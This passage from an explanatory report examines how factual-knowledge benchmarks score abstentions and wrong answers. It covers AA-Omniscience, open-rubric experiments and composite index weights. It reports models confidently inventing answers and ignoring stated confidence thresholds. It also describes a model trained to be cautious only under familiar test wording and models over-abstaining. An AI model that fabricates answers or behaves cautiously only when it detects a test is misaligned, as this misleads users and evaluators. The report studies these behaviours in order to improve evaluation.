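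These rules are closely related to the threshold scores. Suppose a tester takes an answer with a stated probability p and marks it under the abstention-reward rule at every threshold t from 0 to 1. At thresholds below p, the answer counts and earns y. At thresholds above p, the tester treats it as an abstention, which earns t. The average over all thresholds is

∫₀ᵖ y dt + ∫ₚ¹ t dt = py + (1 − p²)/2

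Because y is either 0 or 1, y² = y, and the result can be rearranged as

(1 + y)/2 − (p − y)²/2

The first term depends only on whether the answer was right. The second is half the Brier score, which is subtracted because a lower Brier score is better. For a stated probability of 80%, the average is 0.98 if the answer is right and 0.18 if it is wrong.

The first term matters because a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Calibration error can be gamed in the same way. Under the averaged score, this trick earns 0.5, no more than abstaining at every threshold. An honest model whose answer has probability r of being right has an expected score of (1 + r²)/2, so it does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

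Proper scoring rules in general, not only the Brier score, are mixtures of threshold scores. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* credits this result to Mark Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) and to *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2016) by Werner Ehm and colleagues. The rules differ in how much weight they put on each threshold. If a tester adds up the points a model loses at each threshold by answering when it should have abstained, or abstaining when it should have answered, equal weights give half the Brier score. Weights of 1/(t(1 − t)) at each threshold t give the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Those weights make a threshold of 99% count about 25 times as much as one of 50%, which explains why the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily.

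A leaderboard with one fixed penalty uses only one confidence threshold. Proper scores use more information, but they need a stated confidence for every answer. Ravikumar also warns against comparing models only on the answers they chose to give, because a model that answers only when it is very sure will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis adopted a penalty of 1 in November 2025 with AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the net score defined earlier. The SimpleQA paper had suggested deducting some penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues took up that idea and set the penalty equal to the credit for a correct answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

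The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes the bad ones. One draft question, about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, had many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a 2020 Privy Council case. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tested knowledge of a web page rather than of programming. Jackson and colleagues released 600 of the questions publicly and kept the rest private.

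Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the response counts as not attempted. Partially correct answers and abstentions both earn 0.

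Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5 at its high setting tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, but it got about 49% of all questions wrong, which puts its net score at roughly −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half of GPT-5's accuracy but got only about 22% of all questions wrong, so its net score was higher, at about −6.

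Whether a model scores above zero depends on how hard the questions are, so zero isn't an absolute standard of reliability. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the test was hard enough. The same models would score well above zero on a test of national capitals. Comparing the models is more informative than counting how many score above zero, though the comparison also depends on the penalty. The prompt, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, also gives no confidence threshold for answering. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would abstain on many questions that it should have answered to maximise its net score.

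### Who should set the penalty

In principle, L is the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both compared with getting no answer. If a right answer saves a paralegal 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes an hour, L is 3. Kalai and colleagues illustrate how the harm can vary by contrasting an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. They note that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but puts no numbers on them. They think a 50% threshold doesn't suit every use but is arguably better than the usual 0%. Jackson and colleagues argue for a penalty only for factual knowledge, and accept that in other work, such as writing new software, an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

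A tester who publishes one ranking has to choose a single penalty for wrong answers, even though readers have very different needs. The choice can change which model ranks first. Based on the rounded figures for AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku would overtake the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, at a penalty of about 2. Laboratories therefore have a commercial interest in the size of the penalty, since a high one favours the laboratory that trains its models to abstain most.

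Ravikumar proposes that testers publish results for a range of penalties, so that readers can use the one that matches how bad a wrong answer is for them. One number is enough to specify any penalty in the range, because any set of marks that puts a right answer above an abstention, and an abstention no lower than a wrong answer, gives the same ranking as some threshold t between 0 and 1. The calculation needs only each model's percentages of right and wrong answers. Ravikumar used the published SimpleQA results to do it for eight older models, five of which appear here.

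| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right (score at L = 0) | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 48.1% | 42.7% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.2% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 36.1% | 28.9% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 19.6% | 5.1% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

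With no penalty, o1-preview ranks first and GPT-4o second. At a penalty of 1, o1-preview stays first but GPT-4o drops to sixth of the eight models. At a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first, with fewer than 6% of the questions right.

The hypothetical model that always abstains outscores all of them at both penalties. Ravikumar accepts that abstaining is the right decision at those penalties, since no model in the table correctly answered even half of the questions it attempted, but considers a leaderboard with such a winner useless for judging capability. Publishing scores across the whole range of thresholds helps, because it shows the threshold above which each model is no longer worth consulting, which is 47% for o1-preview and about 39% for GPT-4o. Ravikumar also wants abstention rates published next to the scores, so that readers can distinguish a model that has broad knowledge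 from one that rarely answers.

Mistakes in the answer key limit how large a penalty can usefully be. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions. If each of those errors led the grader to reject a correct answer, even a model that answered every question correctly would have only about a 93.5% chance of earning the point on each one. With a 95% confidence threshold, it should abstain on the whole test unless it could identify the faulty questions. Each rejected answer would also lower its score by 1 + L points, or 10 points at L = 9.

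Re-scoring old responses also can't show how a model would adjust to a penalty, because the model chose which questions to answer before the tester applied any. GPT-4o abstained on 1% of SimpleQA, and it might have abstained far more if it had known that it would lose 9 points for each error. To find out whether a model can adjust in this way, the tester has to state the penalty in the question.

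## Telling the model how it will be scored

Unlike most exam candidates, language models usually aren't told whether a wrong answer will lose them marks, because testers who penalise errors have traditionally applied the penalty when marking without mentioning it in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. They call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions will count, and "closed rubric" if not.

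### What the instruction contains

In the experiments, a short note follows each question. One version tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% of a correct answer. Another describes the same threshold as a 3-point penalty for errors. The version used to measure ordinary accuracy tells the model never to abstain and to make its best guess if unsure.

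If the question doesn't mention the penalty, a model has to respond the same way whatever the penalty is. The Bold model scores higher when errors carry no penalty, and the Careful model scores higher when each error loses a point. With an open rubric, a single model could answer like Bold in the first case and like Careful in the second, scoring 60 and 45 and matching the better model each time. The choice of penalty would then matter less to laboratories, since a high penalty would no longer automatically favour the laboratory whose models abstain most.

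People guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know when they are being tested. Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy tests with closed rubrics, by contrast, keep language models "always in exam mode".

### The four-model case study

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt their consistency check, which makes a model abstain when two of its answers disagree.

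In February 2026 they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no rubric and then with rubrics for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives points per 100 questions. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the score without the check and the second is the score with it. The last two columns give only the scores without the check.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 | Open, L = 3 | Open, L = 9 |
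|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 | −5 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 | −31 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 | −17 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 | −20 | −101 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy under a closed rubric. But under an open rubric, it raises every model's score at every penalty, so a developer would have a reason to adopt it whichever penalty the leaderboard used.

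When the penalty is zero, the rubric forbids abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 71 to 73 therefore shows that a second attempt helps a model that has to guess. It doesn't show that abstaining raises accuracy, so the result is less of a reversal than it looks.

At a penalty of 1, the check also helps under a closed rubric, so the scores without the check show the benefit of stating the penalty more clearly. In those scores, stating the penalty raised Grok 4 from 2 to 22 and GPT-5 from 5 to 18, while the other two models gained less. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with only the check than with only the stated penalty (28 against 18 for GPT-5), and all four models did best with both.

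The open rubric also changes the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 12 points on ordinary accuracy, but by only 4 after the instruction to guess. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from Opus abstaining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to compare models, and they left every model on its default settings.

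All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 9, Gemini 3 Pro's score of −150 means it got at least one question in six wrong, despite an instruction to answer only if it was at least 90% likely to be right. Gemini had the highest score of the four at a penalty of 3 but the lowest at 9. Opus, the least accurate on ordinary questions, lost the fewest points at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence.

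### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with an open rubric

On ordinary SimpleQA questions, o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini. When both were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini did better, getting 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%. The difference is only about 70 questions, but it is statistically significant.

o4-mini hardly changed, since it had answered almost everything anyway. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so it was right on only about 9% of the extra questions it attempted.

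An open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers keeps a cautious model from losing marks for its caution, but does not reward caution. GPT-5-mini came out ahead even though it answered 77% of the questions wrong. Testing whether a model can also hold back requires a penalty above zero.

### Why more abstention isn't compliance

A model that abstains more under a stated rule may not be following the rule. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the independent researcher Dongsun Moon measures how often models abstain separately from whether their decisions follow the stated threshold. A compliant model answers when it puts its chance of being right above the threshold and abstains otherwise. To do this, it must have the option to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and apply the threshold to that estimate. Writing the rule into the prompt can't supply the estimate.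 *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its true chance of success.

Moon tested OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of their training, for 12 versions in all. The prompts used the wording from Kalai and colleagues. In half of the runs, Moon added a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions:

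| Stated threshold | Without the "I abstain" line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, adding a line about the format of the reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have raised abstention or left it unchanged. A tester who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were responding to the penalty, when they were mostly responding to the added line.

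OLMo 3 is an extreme example. With a threshold of 75%, it abstained on 88% of 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, and all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent. A model that declines to answer a question at a threshold of 75% shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the stated threshold changes its beliefs. On average, models gave 13.5% of questions a set of decisions that would be impossible for a model that had fixed beliefs and followed the stated thresholds. For the final version of OLMo 3, the figure was 40%.

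Poor confidence estimates could have caused these failures, so Moon supplied the estimate in another test. Each prompt included the model's own answer, the probability that it was right and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the test doesn't fully separate poor confidence estimates from failure to follow the threshold, because the models' own estimates affected their choices about as much as the one in the prompt.

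Abstention rates stayed flat partly because, with the "I abstain" line, the models were already declining 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, which left little room for an increase. But abstention also failed to rise without the line. Moon ran the same comparison on eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the higher threshold changed their abstention rates by between −0.6 and 4.8 points, even though some had plenty of room to abstain more. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to a probability supplied in the prompt, but this barely carried over to decisions about their own answers.

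None of these is a frontier model, and the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. Evidence on other commercial models is mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which kept answering even at penalties of up to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Models can also be too cautious. In an experiment that Moon cites from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of just 10%.

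A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this using each model's stated confidence, which raised the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, though all stayed below zero. Moon instead used the probability that a model assigned to its answer being true, adjusted using questions with known answers. With this filter, the 12 versions did follow the threshold, answering 46% of questions at 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the method needs suitable questions for the adjustment. When Moon based the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the filtered models scored worse at 75% than they would have by always abstaining.

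### The effect of wording

A leaderboard that adopted open rubrics would have to choose how to word the instruction, and small differences in wording can matter more than the penalty. Moon kept the threshold at 75% and tried several alternatives to the original wording. Average abstention was 24% when the prompt described the rule as a point penalty, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. Asking for a reply of only a few words lowered it to 9%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%.

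*I-CALM* (2026) tests a longer prompt that states the payoffs, asks for a confidence estimate and adds norms for the model to follow. According to Moon, it found that models respond far more to a reward for abstaining than to the size of the error penalty. This seems to conflict with Moon's own results, where the rubric also rewarded abstaining but raising the reward changed little. Moon suggests that models may respond more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much it earns.

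This is a problem for rankings because two testers could choose the same penalty, describe it differently and get very different abstention rates from the same model. Moon recommends that testers report how often models abstain, whether the models' decisions respond to the threshold, which questions the models answer and how the testers identify abstentions. The method of identifying abstentions matters because in many replies the model never explicitly declines to answer. For one reasoning model, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simple rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" counted 1%.

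### Users who never mention a penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. In their opening example, they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Someone who asks about an acronym is unlikely to add that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is careful only when the prompt includes such a note would still have invented an answer.

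There is good reason to hide the scoring from the model in some tests. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before answering, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer but doesn't tell the products this, because it aims to measure how often they abstain as sold, not how well they follow scoring instructions. Kalai and colleagues also see a use for tests with hidden penalties that vary by subject, since these could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. They add that assessing the different harms would be difficult.

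The objection is weaker if someone other than the user can state the threshold. A company that builds a medical service on a model could write a 90% threshold into its standing instructions, and a quiz app could ask for guesses. An open-rubric test would then measure something those companies need to know. But stating a threshold works only if the model follows it, and Moon's models failed to do so, while the frontier models did so only partly.

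Developers also risk training models to be careful only when the models see a rubric. Moon trained OLMo 3 on questions with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it with a 75% threshold in the same wording. The model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered 93–94%. Under rubrics that described the rule as a point penalty, it answered between 32% and 42%, and it did not answer less often as the penalty grew.

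The trained model abstained less than the original when the prompt contained no rule. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, and that a tester who used only the familiar wording could mistake it for a cautious one. Testers could guard against this by varying the wording and including ordinary questions with no rubric. The lower abstention was partly by design, because the training examples always gave an answer when there was no rule, so the experiment doesn't show that open-rubric leaderboards would push laboratories towards such models.

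### Use on leaderboards

No prominent leaderboard seems to have adopted open rubrics by early December 2026. AA-Omniscience comes closest, but its prompt only discourages wrong answers and doesn't include the penalty for them. The open-rubric versions of Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and other well-known tests come from research papers, and the public rankings for those tests don't use them.

Cost probably isn't the main obstacle for tests with short answers. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their experiment, which covered four models, several penalties and the consistency checks. Long agent tasks would cost much more to repeat at each penalty. Multiple-choice and coding tests that can't record an abstention would also need a way to do so.

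An operator who did all this would have a score for each model at each penalty. The models' order can change with the penalty. In the case study, Gemini 3 Pro ranks first at a penalty of 3 and last at 9. To publish a single ranking, the operator would still have to decide how much each score should count.

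## How weights price caution against capability

The weights in a composite score determine how much accuracy a model can give up for each point it gains by making fewer false statements.

### The exchange rate between two measures

In a weighted average, a one-point gain on a measure with weight w₁ offsets a loss of w₁/w₂ points on a measure with weight w₂. In the current Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. A one-point gain in accuracy therefore offsets a two-point drop in the non-hallucination rate.

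This exchange rate is the same at every level. If one model's hallucination rate rises from 4% to 6% and another's rises from 88% to 90%, each needs one more point of accuracy to make up for it. Many buyers would mind the first change more, because that model now makes false statements 50% more often when it lacks the right answer. A tester who weights two measures equally because they seem equally important is also trading them point for point, perhaps unintentionally.

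### Compensatory masking

Whatever the weights, a composite score can be high even when the result on one measure is bad. Lonkar (2026) proves this in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 does far more damage than misreading a letter in a paragraph of text, but a large number of harmless fields can dilute the error in an average over all fields.

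For any score S = Σ wₖqₖ with at least two measures, positive weights that add up to 1, and each qₖ between 0 and 1, a system can have the higher total but do worse on the critical measure. Whichever measure j is chosen as critical, there are two possible systems, A and B, such that A has the higher total but B does better on j. Lonkar calls this result compensatory masking.

To prove it, suppose A scores 0 on the critical measure and 1 on all the others, so its total is 1 − wⱼ. Suppose B scores b on every measure, so its total is b. If b is above 0 but below 1 − wⱼ, A has the higher total even though B scored higher on the critical measure.

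If the critical measure has a weight of 5%, a model A that scores 0 on it and 100 on everything else gets 95 overall and beats a model B that scores 94 on everything. If that measure is the non-hallucination rate, A gives a wrong answer every time it lacks the right one, while B does so only 6% of the time. At this weight, an average gain of about 5.3 points on the other measures is enough to offset a fall from 100 to 0 on the critical one. Raising the weight to 50% makes it harder for high scores elsewhere to mask such a failure, but A would still score 50 and beat a B that scores 49 on everything.

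The proof shows only that such systems are possible, and Lonkar reports no measurements of real systems. The argument also works in reverse, so if accuracy is the critical measure, extreme caution could hide a model's very limited knowledge. Lonkar still thinks composites can be used to rank systems that already meet a minimum standard on each critical measure.

### Geometric means

An operator can make compensation harder by multiplying the scores instead of adding them. The weighted geometric mean is

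G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

In a weighted geometric mean, the trade-off between two measures depends on their current scores. A one-point gain on the first measure offsets a loss of about (w₁/w₂) × (s₂/s₁) points on the second, where w is a measure's weight and s is its score. A point therefore counts for more on a measure where the model scores low, and a score of 0 on any measure makes the composite 0. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, which made it harder for a country to offset poor health or education with high income.

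The next table applies both means to accuracy and non-hallucination, with accuracy given twice the weight. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from AA-Omniscience results that VentureBeat reported in January 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Non-hallucination rate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 55 | 78 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 42 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
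| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 12 | 40.0 | 32.7 |
| Bold model | 60 | 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 0 |

The geometric mean barely affects Careful and Opus, which each have two fairly close scores, but it widens Opus's lead over Gemini from under 3 points to 10. It also gives 0 to both the model that never abstains and the one that always abstains. The 0 for always abstaining is useful because an arithmetic mean gives that model a third of the available points.

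Masking can still happen if the critical measure has a small weight. A model with 1% on a measure weighted at 5% and 100% on everything else has a geometric mean of 79.4%, which beats a model with 79% on every measure.

Multiplication also requires a meaningful zero. The essay *General capability* argues that measures of AI capability generally lack one, and compares them to temperatures in Celsius, which can be sensibly subtracted but not divided. Accuracy has a natural zero, but many ratings don't. Adding 500 to every model's rating would not change the models' ranking under an arithmetic mean, but it could under a geometric mean.

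### Hidden weights

A measure's influence on the ranking depends on how widely the models' scores vary as well as on its stated weight. If every model scores the same on a measure, it has no effect on the ranking, however large its weight. Gemini 3 Pro was 11 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on accuracy and 30 points behind on non-hallucination. With a 10% weight on accuracy and 5% on non-hallucination, Gemini gains 1.1 index points from the first and loses 1.5 from the second. Claude therefore comes out ahead on the two measures combined, even though non-hallucination has half the weight of accuracy.

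Newer models vary even more. In Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience v1.1 results, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable's accuracy is about 9 points higher, which is worth 0.9 index points, while Carbon's lower hallucination rate is worth 2.9.

Changing a measure's scale can have the same effect as changing its weight. AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long business projects, has a weight of 15%, but its result is an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index, the same as 7.5 points of accuracy on AA-Omniscience or 15 points of non-hallucination. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add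 1.5 index points for any model below the upper limit, just as if the weight had doubled. Artificial Analysis says it may change these reference values as models improve, which would change how much a rating point counts relative to accuracy and non-hallucination even if the stated weights stayed the same.

Including several related tests in a composite can also give one ability extra weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and tested the effect of listing the same benchmark more than once. In a ranking that weighted benchmarks equally, adding complete copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places. Lin and Lin's alternative, which gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, reduced this to 0.63 places.

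A composite made up mostly of tests that count correct answers has a similar problem. If all its tests have equal weights, adding another test of this kind reduces any hallucination measure's share of the total weight. Weighting tests by their descriptions may not help much, because tests of physics, law and programming have very different descriptions but can all give zero credit for abstaining.

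### What the Intelligence Index contains

Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, has four categories, each with a weight of 25%. The small November update, version 5.0.1, kept these weights.

| Category | Measure | Weight | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business documents that do well against a rubric and against other models' work |
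| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completed objectives, if no guardrail is broken |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers about long documents that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes good enough for a project to accept |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Computer tasks that pass every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research tasks that pass every test |
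| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Correct answers to physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10% | Correct answers to factual questions |
| General | AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 5% | Avoiding wrong answers when the right one is missing |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Correct answers to expert-level questions |

The non-hallucination rate is the only measure in the table that improves when a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. Guardrails in AutomationBench-AA also reward caution, but in actions rather than answers. In HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, models are prompted for a confidence estimate, but the index uses only the share of correct answers.

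Outsiders can calculate the exchange rates from these weights, but they can't always reproduce a model's exact total. Sebastian Raschka includes index scores in an online gallery of language models. He explains that Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating it uses for a model's total, while the rating on the model's page can still change. Rounding also adds small differences.

### Why the split between accuracy and non-hallucination changed

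Before 2026 the index gave no separate credit for avoiding false statements. Version 3.0 combined ten tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it said the test would add knowledge and the probability of hallucination to what the index measured.

Version 4.0 followed in January 2026 and gave accuracy and non-hallucination a weight of 6.25% each, according to VentureBeat. The two-to-one split arrived in June with version 4.1. The table gives the weights and the index points three models would get from AA-Omniscience under each version. For the two real models, it uses the January results throughout.

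| Version | Accuracy weight | Non-hallucination weight | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | 6.25% | 6.25% | 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.25 |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 4.2 to 5.0.1 (since September 2026) | 10% | 5% | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Hypothetical, accuracy only | 15% | 0% | 6.5 | 8.1 | 0 |

The announcements don't explain the split between accuracy and non-hallucination. Artificial Analysis (2026) described version 4.1 as a shift towards agentic work, which accounts for a general reweighting but not for halving the weight of non-hallucination relative to accuracy. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it wanted to put more weight on private test sets, which are harder for laboratories to game, and named AA-Omniscience among them. That could explain why the test's total weight rose from 12% to 15%, but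 not the split within it, because both parts use the same private questions. The version 5.0 announcement repeats the weights without giving a reason.

One possible reason is that the equal split rewarded abstaining too heavily. Under version 4.0, a model that abstained on every question would have gained more points from AA-Omniscience than either Opus or Gemini. Under the two-to-one split, it would gain fewer points than either of them.

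Opus earns more index points than Gemini under every version in the table, although Gemini had the higher net score, 13 against 10. If the same 15% went entirely to accuracy, Gemini would lead by 1.65 points. The index therefore penalizes Gemini's errors more heavily than net score does, even after the change in the split.

### The break-even confidence for one more guess

A composite score also has a break-even confidence. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish one for its index, so this report calculates it from the index's weights and definitions.

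Suppose a test has N questions and a model has accuracy a and hallucination rate h. With weights w_a for accuracy and w_h for non-hallucination, the test contributes

w_a × a + w_h × (1 − h)

Jackson and colleagues define h as the share of wrong answers among the N(1 − a) responses that weren't fully correct. Suppose the model answers one question on which it would have abstained, with probability p of being right.

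- A right answer raises accuracy by 1/N. It also reduces the number of responses that weren't correct by one, while the number of wrong answers stays the same, so h rises by about h / (N(1 − a)).
- A wrong answer leaves accuracy unchanged and raises h by 1 / (N(1 − a)).

Multiplying the expected change in the contribution by N gives

w_a × p − w_h × (ph + 1 − p) / (1 − a)

This is above 0 when p exceeds

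p* = w_h / (w_a(1 − a) + w_h(1 − h))

The formula is accurate for a large test such as AA-Omniscience v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. A partially correct answer affects neither measure because it is grouped with abstentions.

| Model | Accuracy (a) | Hallucination rate (h) | p* with equal weights | p* with accuracy counting double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
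| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.72 | 0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The June change therefore made guessing much more worthwhile. Under the equal split, Opus could not raise its score by answering a question on which it would have abstained, however confident it was. Under the current split, it gains if its confidence is above 64%, while Gemini 3 Pro still needs 96%. For net score, the break-even confidence is 50% for every model.

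A value of p* above 1 means that replacing an abstention with a certainly correct answer would lower the model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 seems to be just inside this range, although its figure comes from rounded scores and could be as low as 1.00. Suppose it has 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. If one abstention becomes a right answer, accuracy rises by 1 point, which adds 0.10 index points. But wrong answers and abstentions now total 31 instead of 32, so the hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31, or by 2.2 points, which subtracts 0.11 index points.

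This oddity comes from the denominator of the hallucination rate. A laboratory can still gain by teaching its model more facts, as long as some of the new right answers replace wrong ones. If one of Fable's wrong answers became right, both measures would improve.

OpenAI's definition, which divides wrong answers by all questions, would remove the oddity by making the break-even confidence w_h / (w_a + w_h) for every model, or 50% with equal weights and 33% with the current ones. The choice of denominator therefore affects how confident a model must be to benefit from guessing at least as much as the change in weights did. The index's current denominator also penalises a guess more heavily when the model already guesses a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon, which rarely gives a wrong answer, can guess at 59% confidence without lowering its score, but Gemini 3 Pro can't.

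### A model that starts abstaining

The break-even confidence applies to a single answer, but a developer usually changes a model's behaviour on many questions at once. For example, a model might get 54% of the questions right and 40% wrong, and leave 6% unanswered. Its developer then makes it abstain on a further 20% of all the questions, a fifth of which it would have got right. The model now gets 50% right and 24% wrong, and leaves 26% unanswered.

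The hallucination rate falls from 87% (40 of 46) to 48% (24 of 50), which adds 1.95 index points at a weight of 5%. The 4-point drop in accuracy subtracts 0.40, so the model gains about 1.55 points overall from AA-Omniscience. If abstaining also lowers its HLE-Diamond score by 4 points, it loses another 0.40, and the net gain is 1.15. At the launch of version 5.0, first and second place were 1 point apart, at 58 and 57.

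The loss on HLE-Diamond is avoidable in principle. Under AA-Omniscience's instructions, abstaining is better than being wrong, while HLE-Diamond's instructions call for an answer and a confidence estimate. A model that followed both could abstain on the first test and guess on the second.

The same change in behaviour would have had different results under other weights:

| Weights | Change from AA-Omniscience |
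|---|---|
| Version 4.0 (6.25% and 6.25%) | +2.18 |
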